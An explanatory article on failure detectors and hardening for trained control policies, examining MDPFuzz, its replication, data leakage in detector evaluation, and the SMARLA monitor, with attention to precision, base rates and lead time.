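# Failure detectors and hardening for trained control policies, and what they cost in normal performance

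## Control policies, failure detectors and hardening explained

A control policy is a trained model that chooses actions one step at a time for a car, an aircraft, a robot or a game player. Even a very good policy occasionally crashes, often in conditions that its training rarely covered. To reduce crashes, engineers can attach a detector, a separate component that scores the running policy for danger and raises an alarm. They can also harden the policy by training it further on situations in which it fails. Both measures can worsen normal performance, because alarms can interrupt runs that would have ended safely and retraining can spoil behaviour that was fine before. Whether an experiment reveals these harms depends largely on what its designers chose to measure.

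### The decision process behind a policy

The standard description of the problem a policy faces is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023), for example, uses a simulated three-lane highway. The state is a list of 15 numbers describing the motion of the policy's own car and nearby vehicles. At each step the policy picks one of five actions: move left, move right, accelerate, brake or do nothing. The simulator then carries out the transition by updating all the vehicles. The reward is −10 for a collision, 0.1 for keeping to the rightmost lane and up to 0.4 for driving fast.

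An episode is one run from an initial state to an end. On this highway, an episode ends at a collision or after 30 steps. A crash is an episode that reaches a state the test's safety rule forbids, which here means a collision.

"Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on how the car got there. The policy may see only part of the state. On the simulated highway, for example, it observes other vehicles only within a certain range, so strictly speaking it maps observations, rather than states, to actions.

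Training aims at a high return, the sum of the rewards in an episode:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The Q-value, Q(*s*, *a*), is the expected return after taking action *a* in state *s*.

Because the return is a sum, rare crashes barely lower its average. With undiscounted highway rewards, before Zolfagharian and colleagues rescale them to a range of 0 to 1, thirty steps of ideal driving earn 15 points. A policy that drives ideally except for a collision in one episode out of a hundred loses an average of 0.1 points to the penalty and at most another 0.15 to the steps it misses. Its average return falls by less than 2%, so comparing average rewards can easily fail to reveal a real change in safety.

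*MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) describes the main ways of training a control policy. In supervised learning, people label states with the correct action and a neural network learns to reproduce the labels. The neural network versions of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, were trained this way. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions, collects rewards and shifts towards the actions that raise its total reward. This needs no labels, but it works only if somebody can write a sensible reward function. Imitation learning copies an expert's recorded states and actions, or infers a reward function from them, and is useful when good behaviour is easier to demonstrate than to score. Waymo, the self-driving car company, has used it to train an urban driving policy on human drivers. None of these methods guarantees that the policy will avoid a crash.

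### Two interventions

A detector acts at run time and doesn't change the policy's weights, so the policy behaves exactly as it did before until an alarm sounds. The system may then brake, call a human, or hand over to a backup controller, which is simpler and which engineers trust more. Whether the detector prevents a failure depends on this response. A detector can therefore reduce the normal performance of the combined system without making the policy itself any worse. If the system stops at every alarm, for example, each false alarm turns a run that would have succeeded into a failed one.

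Hardening changes the policy's weights before redeployment. Software engineers call it repair when it involves fine-tuning a trained policy on failures found in testing. A hardened policy needs no alarm or backup, but the new weights determine its actions in every state, including those the old weights handled well. A test case that the policy passed before retraining but fails afterwards is called a regression fault.

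An engineer can both add a failure detector and harden the policy. Pang and colleagues used the crashes they found to build a detector and, separately, to repair a policy.

### What a detector can read

Some detectors use the policy's internal activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers while it computes an action. Others use value estimates such as Q-values, and some use only the observations the policy receives and the actions it outputs.

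According to Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of models that judge robot behaviour, a policy's internal features signal a failure before it shows in the scene, but engineers must refit the detector for each policy, while detectors that watch from outside carry over from one policy to another. Many commercial models also give no access to their internals. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, add that a robot policy's hidden states mix the appearance of the scene with the policy's behaviour, so a detector trained on them can learn the look of its training tasks and do worse on new ones. Their own detector reads only the policy's actions.

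Value estimates fall in between. A Q-value is the network's forecast of reward, and if every action has a low one, the policy will probably do badly. Zolfagharian and colleagues class a detector that reads Q-values as black-box because it doesn't need the weights or the training data. This stretches the term, since a product that outputs only steering commands doesn't expose Q-values, and a policy trained purely by imitation may not compute them.

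Most detectors estimate danger from the present moment. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) also give the detector the action the policy is about to take and predict its consequences, hoping to raise the alarm before the robot moves.

### Thresholds, recall and lead time

A detector produces a score at each step and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Recall is the share of failing episodes that trigger an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of safe episodes that do. Lowering the threshold raises both and usually makes the alarm earlier. The threshold is commonly chosen to keep the false positive rate at a tolerable level. Huang and colleagues run their detector on successful episodes held out from training, record the highest score in each, and set the threshold so that a successful run has at most a 15% probability of exceeding it.

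Researchers report the ROC-AUC to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and the AUC is the area under it. This area equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

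Neither recall nor a ROC-AUC over whole episodes measures lead time, the interval between the alarm and the failure. An alarm at the moment of impact would count towards recall even though it would prevent nothing. Lead time matters a great deal for a car and less for a robot arm that has stalled in front of a cupboard. *Sentinel*, a monitor that *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes, detects failures as they occur and does not try to predict them, which suits the stalled arm. Huang and colleagues account for timing by computing the ROC-AUC from only the first quarter of each run, which measures how well the detector separates failures from successes while there is still time to act.

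An alarm that comes before a failure begins may be a forecast, or it may be a false alarm in an episode that later fails for some other reason. Both count toward recall. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a monitor that reads raw activations raised alarms sooner on two groups of robot tasks than one that reads named internal features. But 29 to 38% of its alarms came before the simulator registered the onset of any failure, against 7 to 21% for the other monitor.

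### Precision and base rates

Precision is the share of alarms that are real. It depends on the detector and also on how often the policy fails in the first place, the base rate. For failure rate *p*, recall *R* and false positive rate *F*:

precision = *Rp* / (*Rp* + *F*(1 − *p*))

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy that walks a simulated two-legged robot over rough ground. The policy failed in 1.6% of random tests, which is a realistic base rate. Suppose a detector with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate monitors 10,000 such episodes.

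| Outcome of episode | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Safe | 492 | 9,348 | 9,840 |
| Total | 644 | 9,356 | 10,000 |

Only 152 of the 644 alarms, about 24%, are real. The detector catches nearly every crash, but about three in four of its alarms interrupt a robot that would not have crashed. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 1.5% for half of the alarms to be real, and to about 0.17% for nine in ten to be real.

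Test sets often hide this, because researchers include extra failures to have enough to learn from. Kang and colleagues trained and tested their crash predictors on data in which 30% of the samples were crashes. With that mix, the detector in the table would reach 89% precision. Accuracy, the share of episodes the detector classifies correctly, is misleading when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 1.6%, a detector that never raises an alarm is 98.4% accurate.

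ROC-AUC does not reflect the problem either, because it always compares one failure with one success, however rare failures are. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue for plotting precision against recall when one class is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the common view that the area under that curve is generally better than ROC-AUC for choosing between models. Neither area gives the precision at a chosen threshold and at the real deployment's failure rate, which is what someone responding to the alarms needs.

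A detector can also score well by luck. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports simulations in which random guesses scored around 0.5 on ROC-AUC regardless of the share of positives, though a single favourable run could reach about 0.75.

Whether a precision of 24% is acceptable depends on the response to an alarm. Three needless slowdowns of a few seconds each per prevented crash seem acceptable, but three needless halts in the fast lane do not.

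### Fuzzers and adversaries

Detectors and repairs both need examples of failure, but a good policy rarely fails on its own. A fuzzer is a program that searches for crashes by automatically generating and mutating test conditions. Fuzzers for control policies, such as MDPFuzz, typically change the starting conditions of an episode, such as the positions of other cars, and then let it run undisturbed. The conditions should be realistic and the task solvable, because otherwise a crash is not evidence of a flaw in the policy. To enforce this, Kang and colleagues run an independently trained policy from the same start and count the crash only if that second policy succeeds.

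An adversary is an opponent or disturbance optimised to make the policy fail. It may play against the policy, as in a board game, or tamper with its inputs throughout the episode. In the tampering case, the policy receives *o* + δ instead of the true observation *o*, and the adversary chooses the error δ to make the return as low as possible, subject to a limit on its size. In driving, for example, this adversary slightly distorts the policy's observations of an ordinary road, whereas a fuzzer makes the road unusual and leaves the observations accurate. Adversarial training hardens a policy by including such attacks in its training.

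Adversaries often use the policy's internals, for example by following the network's gradients to the most damaging error. Kang and colleagues note that this tends to make these adversaries slow. Most fuzzers need only the policy's visible behaviour.

Neither tool measures how often a policy fails in normal use, because both are designed to search for failures. Kang and colleagues tested the same driving policy in the simulator CARLA with random testing and with MDPFuzz. Random testing found a valid crash in 6.6% of its test cases, and MDPFuzz found one in 15.2%. They also counted failing to reach the destination in time as a crash.

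### Three measures of a hardened policy

Clean performance is how well a policy does in ordinary conditions, without an attack or a selection of hard cases. It is distinct from performance under the attack used in training and performance under an attack that training did not include. A policy can improve on one of these three and get worse on another.

Kang and colleagues test each repaired policy on 1,000 random configurations to measure the clean failure rate and regression faults. They then rerun the fuzzer that found the crashes used in the repair, with the same starting seeds and settings, and finally run the other fuzzers. A drop in crashes under the original fuzzer is weak evidence by itself, because the policy may have learned to handle little beyond the region that fuzzer searches. The other fuzzers test whether the repair also works outside that region. For a policy hardened against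 an adversary, the corresponding test is a different kind of attack, or a new adversary optimised against the hardened policy.

The clean failure rate can also miss faults that a repair introduces. If a policy fails 16 of 1,000 configurations before repair and a different 16 afterwards, the rate is unchanged, but the repair has introduced 16 regression faults. A test of 1,000 episodes is also too small to measure such rare failures precisely, because chance alone can shift a measured rate of 1.6% by about 0.8 percentage points in either direction. A repair that raised the true rate from 1.6% to 2.0%, a quarter more crashes, could easily go unnoticed. To detect that increase four times out of five, a tester would need roughly 17,000 fresh episodes for each version of the policy.

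## MDPFuzz: a crash search and a detector that reads neuron activations

MDPFuzz is a fuzzer that searches a simulator for starting conditions from which a control policy crashes. Pang and colleagues presented it at a software testing conference in 2022. They then built a detector meant to distinguish the policy's neuron activations in those crashing runs from its activations in normal runs. They describe the detector as a way to harden all five policies they tested, although it doesn't change the policies' weights. The detector's only examples of failure came from the fuzzer, so the detector's quality depends on which crashes the fuzzer finds.

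### Crashes rather than odd decisions

Earlier tools for testing neural networks mostly looked for inconsistent outputs. For example, a tester might add rain to a road photograph and count an error if the network's steering angle changed a lot. Pang and colleagues argue that this standard is too strict for a control policy, which acts many times a second and can correct itself. They forced a driving policy that had won the camera-only track of a competition in CARLA to turn right when it would have driven almost straight. The car returned to normal within a few frames.

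They then ran the policy 1,000 times from random starts. Each run lasted ten seconds, or 100 frames, and in randomly chosen frames they forced the steering to full left or full right. A single forced frame never caused a collision. Forcing 10% of the frames caused collisions in 2.3% of runs, and forcing half caused collisions in only 11.5%.

This result supports MDPFuzz's choice of test, though it probably understates how dangerous bad steering can be. If the forced turns are randomly left or right, they partly cancel out, so a steady pull to one side would be a harsher test. Even so, a tester who counted every odd steering angle as a fault would mostly report harmless ones.

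MDPFuzz therefore counts only crashes. A crash means hitting a vehicle or building in CARLA, a collision between aircraft in ACAS Xu, and a fall for a walking robot. The initial state must also be valid, and it must be solvable, meaning that an optimal policy starting there would never crash.

### The search loop

MDPFuzz changes only the initial state of an episode. Altering a frame halfway through could produce an impossible sequence, such as a car that jumps sideways between two frames. The fuzzer first spends two hours sampling random initial states to fill a pool of seeds. For the next 12 hours it repeats four steps:

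1. Pick a seed from the pool at random, favouring seeds with high sensitivity.
2. Mutate it slightly, within limits set for that environment.
3. Run the policy from the mutated state and record the rewards and the sequence of states.
4. If the policy crashes, save the mutant as a finding. If it doesn't, add the mutant to the pool when its total reward is lower than its parent's or its sequence of states is unlike those seen before.

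Sensitivity measures how much a small change to the start affects the total reward. MDPFuzz adds a small random perturbation Δ*s* to the seed, runs the policy again, and compares the new total reward *r*′ with the old one, *r*:

*E* = |*r* − *r*′| / ‖Δ*s*‖

MDPFuzz picks each seed with probability equal to its *E* divided by the sum of *E* over the pool. If a small change to one car's position makes the reward drop sharply, the seed is probably close to a failure, so its mutants are worth trying.

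The estimate contains noise that is not in the formula, because some of the simulators are partly random. In CARLA, for example, other vehicles choose their direction at random at intersections, so part of the difference between *r* and *r*′ can come from the traffic rather than the perturbation.

MDPFuzz limits its mutations to keep every starting state valid and solvable. In CARLA, it changes the positions and angles of all 100 vehicles, and the simulator rejects abnormal arrangements. In ACAS Xu, it keeps the aircraft below 1,100 feet per second. In BipedalWalker, an obstacle course for a simulated two-legged robot, the first 20 frames are always flat and there is flat ground between any two hurdles.

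These rules make it likely that a start is solvable, but they don't prove it for any particular start. The second-policy test that Kang and colleagues use is stricter. Solvability matters most for ACAS Xu, where Pang and colleagues report that many crashes came from starts in which the two aircraft will collide unless they turn early enough. They state on their project page, *evaluation results*, that optimal actions would have avoided the collisions.

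### Measuring whether a run is new

Step 4 requires judging whether a run differs from earlier ones. Comparing a run of the CARLA policy directly with 3,000 earlier runs took 157 seconds. Pang and colleagues instead estimate the probability density of the run's whole sequence of states, and treat a low density as a sign that the fuzzer has found something new. This takes 0.25 seconds regardless of the number of earlier runs.

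Under the Markov property, the density of a sequence breaks up into terms that involve at most two neighbouring states:

p(*s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) = p(*s*₀) × ∏ₜ [ p(*s*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) / p(*s*ₜ) ]

The product runs over all steps from *t* = 0 to *n* − 1. Each ratio is the density of the next state given the current one. MDPFuzz therefore needs only two estimates, one for single states and one for pairs of neighbouring states, and it uses a Gaussian mixture model for each. Such a model is a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions:

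p(*s*) = Σₖ φₖ N(*s* | μₖ, Σₖ)

Here φₖ is the weight of the *k*th bell, μₖ its centre and Σₖ its spread. Both models have ten bells. When a run's density falls below a threshold τ of 0.01, MDPFuzz updates both models with that run, so similar runs no longer count as new. In one example, a run with a density of 0.008 entered the pool, and after the update its density rose to 0.048.

A difficulty with the formula is that densities, unlike probabilities, can be greater than 1. A run of 100 frames multiplies 99 ratios together. If each is 1.1, the product is about 12,500, and if each is 0.9, it is about 0.00003. Small errors in the two models can therefore make a run look completely familiar or completely new. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) rebuilt the method in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* and observed a similar pattern, with most density values near either zero or infinity.

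### Crashes in five policies

Pang and colleagues tested five policies for 12 hours each and found 598 crashes in total. Two drive in CARLA, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other by imitation. The other three are the ACAS Xu networks, the BipedalWalker policy, and a team of three agents in Coop Navi, a game where they must reach landmarks without bumping into each other.

| Policy | Frames per run | Mutants tested | Crashes | Crashes per 1,000 mutants |
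|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 100 | 3,587 | 164 | 46 |
| CARLA, imitation learning | 200 | 3,160 | 89 | 28 |
| BipedalWalker | 300 | 6,695 | 129 | 19 |
| ACAS Xu | 100 | 161,628 | 136 | 0.8 |
| Coop Navi | 100 | 530,805 | 80 | 0.2 |

In one of the CARLA crashes, the car starts from rest with nothing touching it. The policy accelerates without steering, and the car hits a fence five seconds later. The car could have avoided the crash by turning left or reversing.

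The crash counts depend on the simulator's speed, since 12 hours allow about 150 times as many tests in Coop Navi as in CARLA. Each crashing starting state is also counted separately, even though several mutants of one seed may crash for the same reason. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025), the paper on a later fuzzer called *CureFuzz*, partly corrects for this by dividing the crashes into grid cells and counting each occupied cell once.

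To test whether the density estimate helps, Pang and colleagues reran the search from the same seeds without it, keeping a mutant only if its reward fell. This version found far fewer crashes. On ACAS Xu, the two versions found about the same number of crashes for about four hours. Then the simpler version ran out of seeds, and the full one found 37 more crashes. They did not compare either version with random testing.

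### The 2024 replication

Mazouni and Gotlieb reviewed MDPFuzz's released code before running it and found serious bugs. In Coop Navi, the pool stored references to the initial states instead of copies, so the simulation overwrote them as it ran. The pool filled up with final states in which the agents had already collided or finished. The Coop Navi code also never used the perturbed states when computing sensitivity. In BipedalWalker, about 20% of mutations changed nothing.

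The code also differed from the published method. It capped each ratio in the density formula at 1, so the product could never grow during a run. It updated the single-state model with only the first state of each run and the pair model with 10% of the states. Pang and colleagues defended these partial updates by email as a compromise between speed and accuracy. The version without density guidance existed only for BipedalWalker, and it still computed the densities without using them.

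Mazouni and Gotlieb first patched this code and repeated the original comparison on ACAS Xu, BipedalWalker, Coop Navi and the reinforcement-learning setting in CARLA. The version without density guidance found more crashes in all of them except CARLA. They could match the original Coop Navi result only by leaving the bugs in, which suggests that the original evaluation had them too. If so, the 80 crashes and half a million mutants in the Coop Navi row of the table aren't reliable.

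They then reimplemented the method from its published description and added three environments: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and driving a taxi on a grid. Each search method had the same budget of 5,000 tests, so MDPFuzz was not penalized for the time it spent estimating densities. The version without density guidance still found at least as many crashes in all seven environments. It found 175% more in ACAS Xu and 33% more in CARLA, and the two versions were close in the other five. They also tried 20 combinations of the mixture models' size and update rate, and three values of the threshold τ, but found no setting that justified the density estimate.

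Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that the original experiment came out the other way because Pang and colleagues ran the simpler version with the density code still on, which wasted time on numbers it didn't use. This would have slowed the simpler version considerably in most of the environments, where MDPFuzz spent more time on densities than on running the policy. In CARLA, each mutant took about 12 seconds in the original experiment, so an extra quarter of a second hardly matters. But Mazouni and Gotlieb concede that wasted time doesn't fully explain the difference, and their equal-budget experiment shows no benefit from the densities even when time is ignored.

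The evidence for the rest of the search is stronger. Both versions beat random testing in six of the seven environments and tied with it on the spacecraft, whose policy fails in only about 0.5% of starts. Kang and colleagues later found that MDPFuzz outperformed all the other methods they ran, with random testing second on two of three benchmarks.

The replication also doesn't rule out other ways of rewarding novelty, and Mazouni and Gotlieb limit their conclusion to the density model in MDPFuzz. *CureFuzz* replaces the density with a curiosity score and reports 658 crashes in BipedalWalker, against 126 for MDPFuzz.

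### How the activation detector works

The replication tested the search but not the detector, so the evidence for the detector still comes from the original experiment. Pang and colleagues first recorded the policies' neuron activations in crashing runs, normal runs and runs from randomly mutated starts, then plotted them with t-SNE, a method that projects points with many dimensions onto two while trying to keep close neighbours together. The crashing runs formed separate groups in all five policies, and the randomly mutated runs mostly mixed with the normal ones. But t-SNE can exaggerate the gaps between groups, so the plot is better treated as a reason to build a detector than as evidence that one will work.

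The detector uses mean-shift clustering, which repeatedly moves each point to the average position of its neighbours within a certain radius until the point stops moving. Points that end up in the same place form a cluster. The user doesn't have to choose the number of clusters beforehand, but a smaller radius produces more of them.

Pang and colleagues computed cluster centres for normal and abnormal activations. When the policy reaches a new state, the detector measures the distance from the policy's activations to these centres, and classes the state as abnormal if the activations are too far from the normal centres. For each policy, they used 6,000 activations, half of them from crashes that MDPFuzz had found. They tested the detector on a random 20% of these samples, and its ROC-AUC was above 0.78 for every policy.

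This AUC compares single moments within runs, whereas a user of the detector wants to know about whole runs.

### Frames from the same run in training and test data

The abnormal half of the data contains 3,000 activations, but the fuzzer found only 80 to 164 crashes per policy. If each frame supplies one activation, each crashing run must have contributed 18 to 38 activations on average. If Pang and colleagues pooled the crashes from three separate 12-hour searches, the average would still be at least six.

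A random split of individual samples puts frames from the same run in both the training and test sets. For a run with 18 frames in the data, the chance that a given test frame has no other frame from its run in the training set is 0.2 to the power of 17, or practically zero. With six frames, it is about 0.03%. In CARLA, neighbouring frames are a tenth of a second apart, and the view from the car barely changes in that time, so many test frames may be near-copies of training frames.

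This kind of leakage is a familiar mistake. An engineer interviewed for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) described pooling images from several vehicles and splitting them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, recommends keeping dependent samples together, for instance by putting all images of one patient on the same side of the split. For a policy, the equivalent is splitting by episode.

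The size of the effect varies widely. In *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024), moving 10 to 20% of leaked images into a previously clean split of driving data raised the model's scores sharply. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) examines classifiers trained on overlapping stretches of sensor recordings. Spacing the stretches 100 readings apart instead of two lowered the median precision under a random split by 0.256, partly because there were fewer near-copies and partly because there was less training data. The paper reports random-split results only as an upper bound.

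The activation detector may be less affected by leakage than these models, since a cluster centre averages many points rather than storing each one. But with a small radius, mean-shift could give every run its own cluster, and a test frame would then fall close to a centre computed from neighbouring frames in the same run. Leakage among the normal runs probably matters more than leakage among the crashes, because the alarm depends on distance from the normal clusters. A normal frame from a familiar run will look safe, while one from a new road might set off the alarm. The reported AUC is therefore likely to be too high, but measuring by how much would require repeating the experiment with whole runs held out.

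Holding out whole runs might not be enough either, because two mutants of the same seed can begin with almost identical traffic and crash into the same fence. To keep such similar runs from appearing in both the training and test sets, a tester would have to put all the descendants of a seed in the same set.

### What the detector learned to recognise

All the abnormal examples came from MDPFuzz's crash search, which favours sensitive seeds and keeps mutants whose runs are unusual or earn little reward. The crashing runs may therefore start from more unusual conditions than the normal ones, as well as ending badly. A detector could reach a good AUC by recognising the unusual conditions alone, but it would then raise false alarms whenever the policy handled an unusual situation well.

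The runs from randomly mutated starts are a partial control. They looked normal in the t-SNE plot, so mutation by itself doesn't produce the abnormal pattern. But the fuzzer also selects for unusual runs, which random mutation doesn't do. The thousands of mutants that MDPFuzz had already tested without causing a crash would have been a better control, because many of them were unusual enough to enter the pool. If the detector separated these from the crashes, it would have to be responding to danger and not just to novelty.

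The detector may also miss crashes that MDPFuzz doesn't find. Mazouni and Gotlieb used t-SNE to make two-dimensional plots of the starting states that led to crashes under each search method. In CARLA and Coop Navi, the crashes found by random testing were spread widely over the plot, while the fuzzers' crashes were concentrated in a few clusters. In ACAS Xu, each method seemed to find different crashes. Mazouni and Gotlieb warn against reading much into such plots of high-dimensional data, and the CARLA starting states have 406 dimensions. Still, crashes from random testing would be a harder test for the detector and closer to what a deployed policy might encounter.

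### Access to the policy's internals

MDPFuzz is a black-box method that uses only the states and rewards resulting from the policy's actions. Pang and colleagues present this as an advantage for testing commercial products whose internals are hidden. Their detector, however, needs the policy's neuron activations, so a customer could use MDPFuzz to find crashes in a purchased driving policy but would need the manufacturer's help to install the detector.

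Even the manufacturer would have some extra work with ACAS Xu, which uses 45 separate neural networks. Neurons in one network don't naturally correspond to neurons in another, so the detector would need a separate set of clusters for each network or some way to make their activations comparable. Spreading 3,000 normal samples evenly over 45 networks would give each only about 67.

### From a score to an alarm

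An AUC of 0.78 doesn't establish that the detector can achieve good precision and good recall together, though Pang and colleagues take it as a sign of this. For example, if the scores of normal and abnormal frames followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 5% false positive rate would catch only about 29% of the abnormal frames. Catching 90% of them would mean also flagging about 58% of the normal frames.

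The test data also contain as many abnormal frames as normal ones. With that mix, the stricter of these two thresholds has a precision of about 85%. If only 1.6% of frames were abnormal, precision would be about 9%.

Error rates for whole runs can differ greatly from those for single frames. Missing 71% of the abnormal frames may not matter much, because a single early alarm can be enough to save the run. But with a 5% false alarm rate per frame, more than 99% of safe 100-frame runs would contain at least one false alarm if the frames were independent. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring frames resemble each other, and an engineer could reduce it further by requiring several flagged frames in a row before sounding the alarm. The AUC for single frames doesn't measure how well the detector would work on whole runs, with or without that rule.

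The AUC doesn't measure lead time either, since the abnormal class may include activations from the moment of impact, which are probably the easiest to recognise. Reporting the AUC separately for each second before impact would show how well the detector works early enough to help.

Pang and colleagues never let the detector intervene while a policy was running. They did not measure how many crashes it prevented or how much its false alarms reduced normal performance, so the claim that it hardens the policies is untested. Their separate experiment on repairing the ACAS Xu networks did include a new search for crashes and a comparison of rewards on ordinary starts.

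The missing response to an alarm would also have to differ for each policy. The car that hit the fence had started from rest, and braking at almost any point in the first few seconds would probably have prevented the crash. A two-legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over. An aircraft can't stop, so an alarm in ACAS Xu would have to hand control to another collision-avoidance system. The obvious candidate is the original ACAS Xu, which looks up its actions in a large table, but engineers developed the neural networks to avoid storing that table in memory.

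## SMARLA: predicting unsafe episodes from an agent's value estimates

SMARLA is a detector that estimates, while a policy runs, the probability that the episode will end in a crash, using the policy's Q-values. Unlike the MDPFuzz detector, which classifies single moments from neuron activations, it predicts the outcome of the whole episode. Zolfagharian and colleagues also tested it on fresh runs of each policy, so frames from one run could not appear in both the training and the test data.

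### From Q-values to abstract states

A policy trained by Q-learning takes the action with the highest Q-value. SMARLA treats two states as the same if the network gives them nearly the same Q-values for every action. It divides each Q-value by a bucket size *d* and rounds up:

φ(*s*) = (⌈Q(*s*, *a*₁)/*d*⌉, ⌈Q(*s*, *a*₂)/*d*⌉, …)

All states with the same result form one abstract state. Suppose there are two actions and *d* = 0.5. Dividing the Q-values (3.1, 2.8) by *d* gives 6.2 and 5.6, which round up to (7, 6). A state with Q-values (3.4, 2.6) gives 6.8 and 5.2, which also round up to (7, 6), so the two states share an abstract state. A state with (3.6, 2.8) becomes (8, 6), so it belongs to a different one.

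The rounding can hide which action the policy will take. Q-values of (3.4, 3.1) and (3.1, 3.4) both become (7, 7), although the policy takes the first action in one state and the second in the other. A smaller *d* makes such mergers rarer but produces more abstract states.

SMARLA represents an episode as a list with one entry for each abstract state that appeared in the training data. An entry is 1 if the episode has visited that state so far and 0 if it hasn't. A random forest, a collection of decision trees trained on random resamples of the same data, learns from these lists and from labels marking each training episode as safe or unsafe. While the policy runs, SMARLA updates the list at every step and uses the trees' average output as its estimate of the crash probability.

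### Three alarm rules

The trees usually disagree, and SMARLA uses their disagreement to put an interval around the average:

interval = mean ± 1.96 × σ/√*m*

Here σ is the standard deviation of the trees' outputs and *m* is the number of trees. An engineer can set the alarm to trigger when the interval's upper end, mean or lower end reaches 50%. The upper-bound rule gives the earliest alarms but also the most false alarms. The lower-bound rule triggers only when little uncertainty remains across the trees' outputs, so its alarms come later and it can miss crashes.

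The interval measures how precisely *m* trees estimate the forest's average vote. It therefore doesn't support Zolfagharian and colleagues' interpretation of the upper bound as a value that the actual crash probability has a 97.5% chance of staying below. Adding trees narrows the interval even if the forest is badly wrong, and the trees can all make the same error because they are trained on the same few hundred crashes. To find out whether a score of 50% means a 50% risk, a tester would have to collect many moments with that score and count how often a crash followed.

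If each tree votes "safe" or "unsafe", the mean determines σ, so the three rules are equivalent to three thresholds on the mean, which an engineer could set directly. Zolfagharian's doctoral thesis, *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (2024), describes the forest's settings as standard, which usually means 100 trees. With 100 voting trees, the upper-bound rule raises the alarm when the mean reaches about 40%, and the lower-bound rule when it reaches about 60%.

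### Results in three environments

In Cart-Pole, the policy pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, and a crash means the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. In Mountain-Car, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb the hill on its right, and a crash means crossing the left border. The third environment is the three-lane highway. The forests learned from 2,200 episodes in each of the first two environments and 4,000 on the highway. Between 215 and 279 of the episodes in each environment were unsafe.

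Each test used 1,000 new episodes from random starts. SMARLA predicted all 99 crashes in Cart-Pole and all 132 in Mountain-Car, but only 40 of 59 on the highway. The table shows results for the three rules. "Highway, counts" is a version that counts visits to each abstract state within an episode.

| Environment | Alarm rule | Average step of alarm | Average steps left before crash | False alarms | False positive rate |
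|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain-Car | Upper bound | 21.0 | 74.2 | 2 | 0.2% |
| | Mean | 32.5 | 62.7 | 1 | 0.1% |
| | Lower bound | 44.4 | 50.8 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Cart-Pole | Upper bound | 41.4 | 104.5 | 11 | 1.2% |
| | Mean | 48.8 | 96.5 | 2 | 0.2% |
| | Lower bound | 56.9 | 83.4 | 0 | 0% |
| Highway | Upper bound | 4.0 | 3.1 | 46 | 4.9% |
| | Mean | 4.2 | 2.9 | 40 | 4.3% |
| | Lower bound | 3.6 | 3.0 | 38 | 4.0% |
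| Highway, counts | Upper bound | 6.2 | 4.0 | 67 | 7.1% |
| | Mean | 6.7 | 3.6 | 51 | 5.4% |
| | Lower bound | 6.4 | 2.9 | 39 | 4.1% |

In Cart-Pole, the upper-bound rule gives about 21 more steps of warning than the lower-bound rule, with 11 false alarms in 901 safe episodes, which looks like a good trade-off. On the highway, it gives almost no extra warning. The lower-bound alarm even appears to come earlier there on average, although this can't happen within a single episode because the upper bound always reaches 50% first. The lower-bound rule probably never raises an alarm in some of the episodes where the upper-bound alarm comes late, so those episodes are left out of the lower-bound average.

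Zolfagharian and colleagues report precision and recall of about 97% on the highway by step 15. Both figures average the safe and unsafe classes, weighted by the number of episodes in each, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have a recall of 94.1%. They therefore also report an F1-score, which combines precision and recall, with both classes weighted equally. It reached 99.5% in Mountain-Car and 95% in Cart-Pole within 60 steps, but only 85% on the highway. The version with counts reached 91.9% there, but not until step 20.

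Even the F1-score overstates how well the monitor would perform in real use, because it grades the forest's prediction at a given step. An early false alarm that has faded by that step doesn't lower the score, even though a real car would already have braked. The 46 false alarms in the table include every safe drive in which the upper bound reached 50% at any point. Alarms sounded in between 40 and 59 of the crashes, so between 47% and 56% of all alarms were real. A car that stopped at every alarm would have cut short about one safe drive in 20. This is only an estimate, because the experiment let every episode continue after the alarm.

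The test episodes contained crashes at the policies' natural rate of 6 to 13%. If the Cart-Pole policy crashed in only 1.6% of episodes, like the walking robot that Kang and colleagues tested, the share of alarms that were real would drop from 90% to about 58%.

### How early the alarms come

According to the paper's summary, SMARLA makes accurate predictions roughly halfway through an episode. On the highway, for example, 48% of the episode reportedly remains at step 15. That percentage matches the average length of all episodes, most of which are safe, at 29 steps. The crashes that SMARLA predicted happened around step 7 on average, and most of them had already happened by step 15.

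The lead times in the table are the better guide because they run from each alarm to the crash itself. On the highway, the average is three steps and the shortest is one. In one example, the car moves into the right lane and speeds up behind a slower vehicle. The estimated risk starts to rise at step 12 and passes 50% at step 14, when the car is already closing in on that vehicle.

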